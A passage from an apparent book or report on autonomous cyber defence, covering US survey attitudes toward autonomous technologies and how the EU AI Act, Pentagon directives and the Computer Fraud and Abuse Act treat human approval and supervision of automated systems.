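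Before the current generation of AI, Americans were ambivalent about letting algorithms defend them without asking permission. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about four uses of autonomous technology. The cyber-defence question described automated responses that "require no input from humans to operate after activation". Answers ranged from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), so 2.5 is neutral.

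| Technology | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Support for autonomous cyber defence fell from just above neutral to just below it, though people still preferred it to autonomous weapons. On average, they were close to "very concerned" about its safety, but no more worried than they were about the safety of the other technologies. Respondents who were highly familiar with AI were about 6% more supportive of autonomous cyber defence than those with low familiarity. Familiarity made no such difference to support for autonomous weapons.

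Horowitz and colleagues also found that support for autonomous weapons rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. If attitudes to cyber defence respond to urgency in the same way, a serious attack could quickly make people more willing to delegate, but the survey does not show this. When asked how likely they would be to use autonomous cyber defence themselves, respondents averaged 2.23 in 2020, lower than their general support.

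These answers are old, and few respondents would ever have to decide how a company defends its network. People's behavior may be better evidence. Claude Code users often switched permission checks off, although nobody had persuaded the public that this was wise. Programmers tired of clicking may simply have stopped considering the survey's question.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, override them and stop them. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must, with some exceptions, confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

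Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Much defensive software will probably be exempt anyway. AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, but according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. The Act also exempts military systems. *Humans in the Loop* used the Act's 2021 draft as an example of how not to regulate.

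Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Many officials believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official responsible for the update, calls that a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy.

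The directive instead requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but not to approve each shot. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions, which include systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases under an operator's supervision, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode is close to what this exemption describes. The Department of Defense directive also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it does not cover cyber operations.

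These rules may change soon. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The military's plans are moving from human approval towards human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a doctrine approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says the speed of war may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

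Other Pentagon guidance, which took effect on 8 September 2026, does require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions that are critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. So an AI's repair to such a function has to wait for approval, while an automatic interceptor doesn't. That makes sense under the rule for a single alarm, because most repairs, unlike the interception of a missile, can wait a day.

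ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo of 28 September to weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using anti-drone systems. Anyone who rejects a request must explain why in writing. The memo speeds up the supply of these systems without changing the rules for operating them. But officials who must justify only their refusals will probably approve more systems, including some they should have refused.

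The law is much stricter when a defender enters someone else's computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation and has no general exception for self-defence. A company may disconnect its own infected server, but it may not break into the server attacking it, which often belongs to another of the attacker's victims. A modern Welchia would be illegal however well it worked. Governments can obtain permission that companies can't. In 2021 a US court authorised the FBI to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. The judge approved the whole operation in advance.

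Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. Those talks don't cover software that defends computer networks.

| Rule | What it requires of people | Does it cover automated cyber defence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervision, with the power to override and stop | Mostly not |
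| EU AI Act, remote identification | Prior approval by two people | No |
| Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons | Senior approval of the weapon, but not of each attack | No |
| Directive 3000.09, exempt defensive systems | Supervision by an operator | No |
| Pentagon software guidance | Prior approval of AI changes to critical functions | Yes, for changes to software |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Authorisation before entering a computer | Yes, outside the defender's own systems |

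None of these rules requires a company to ask a person before its guardian disconnects one of the company's own servers. The company can set $C$ based on its own losses, and its customers may not learn how little weight it gave to their losses until after a false alarm.
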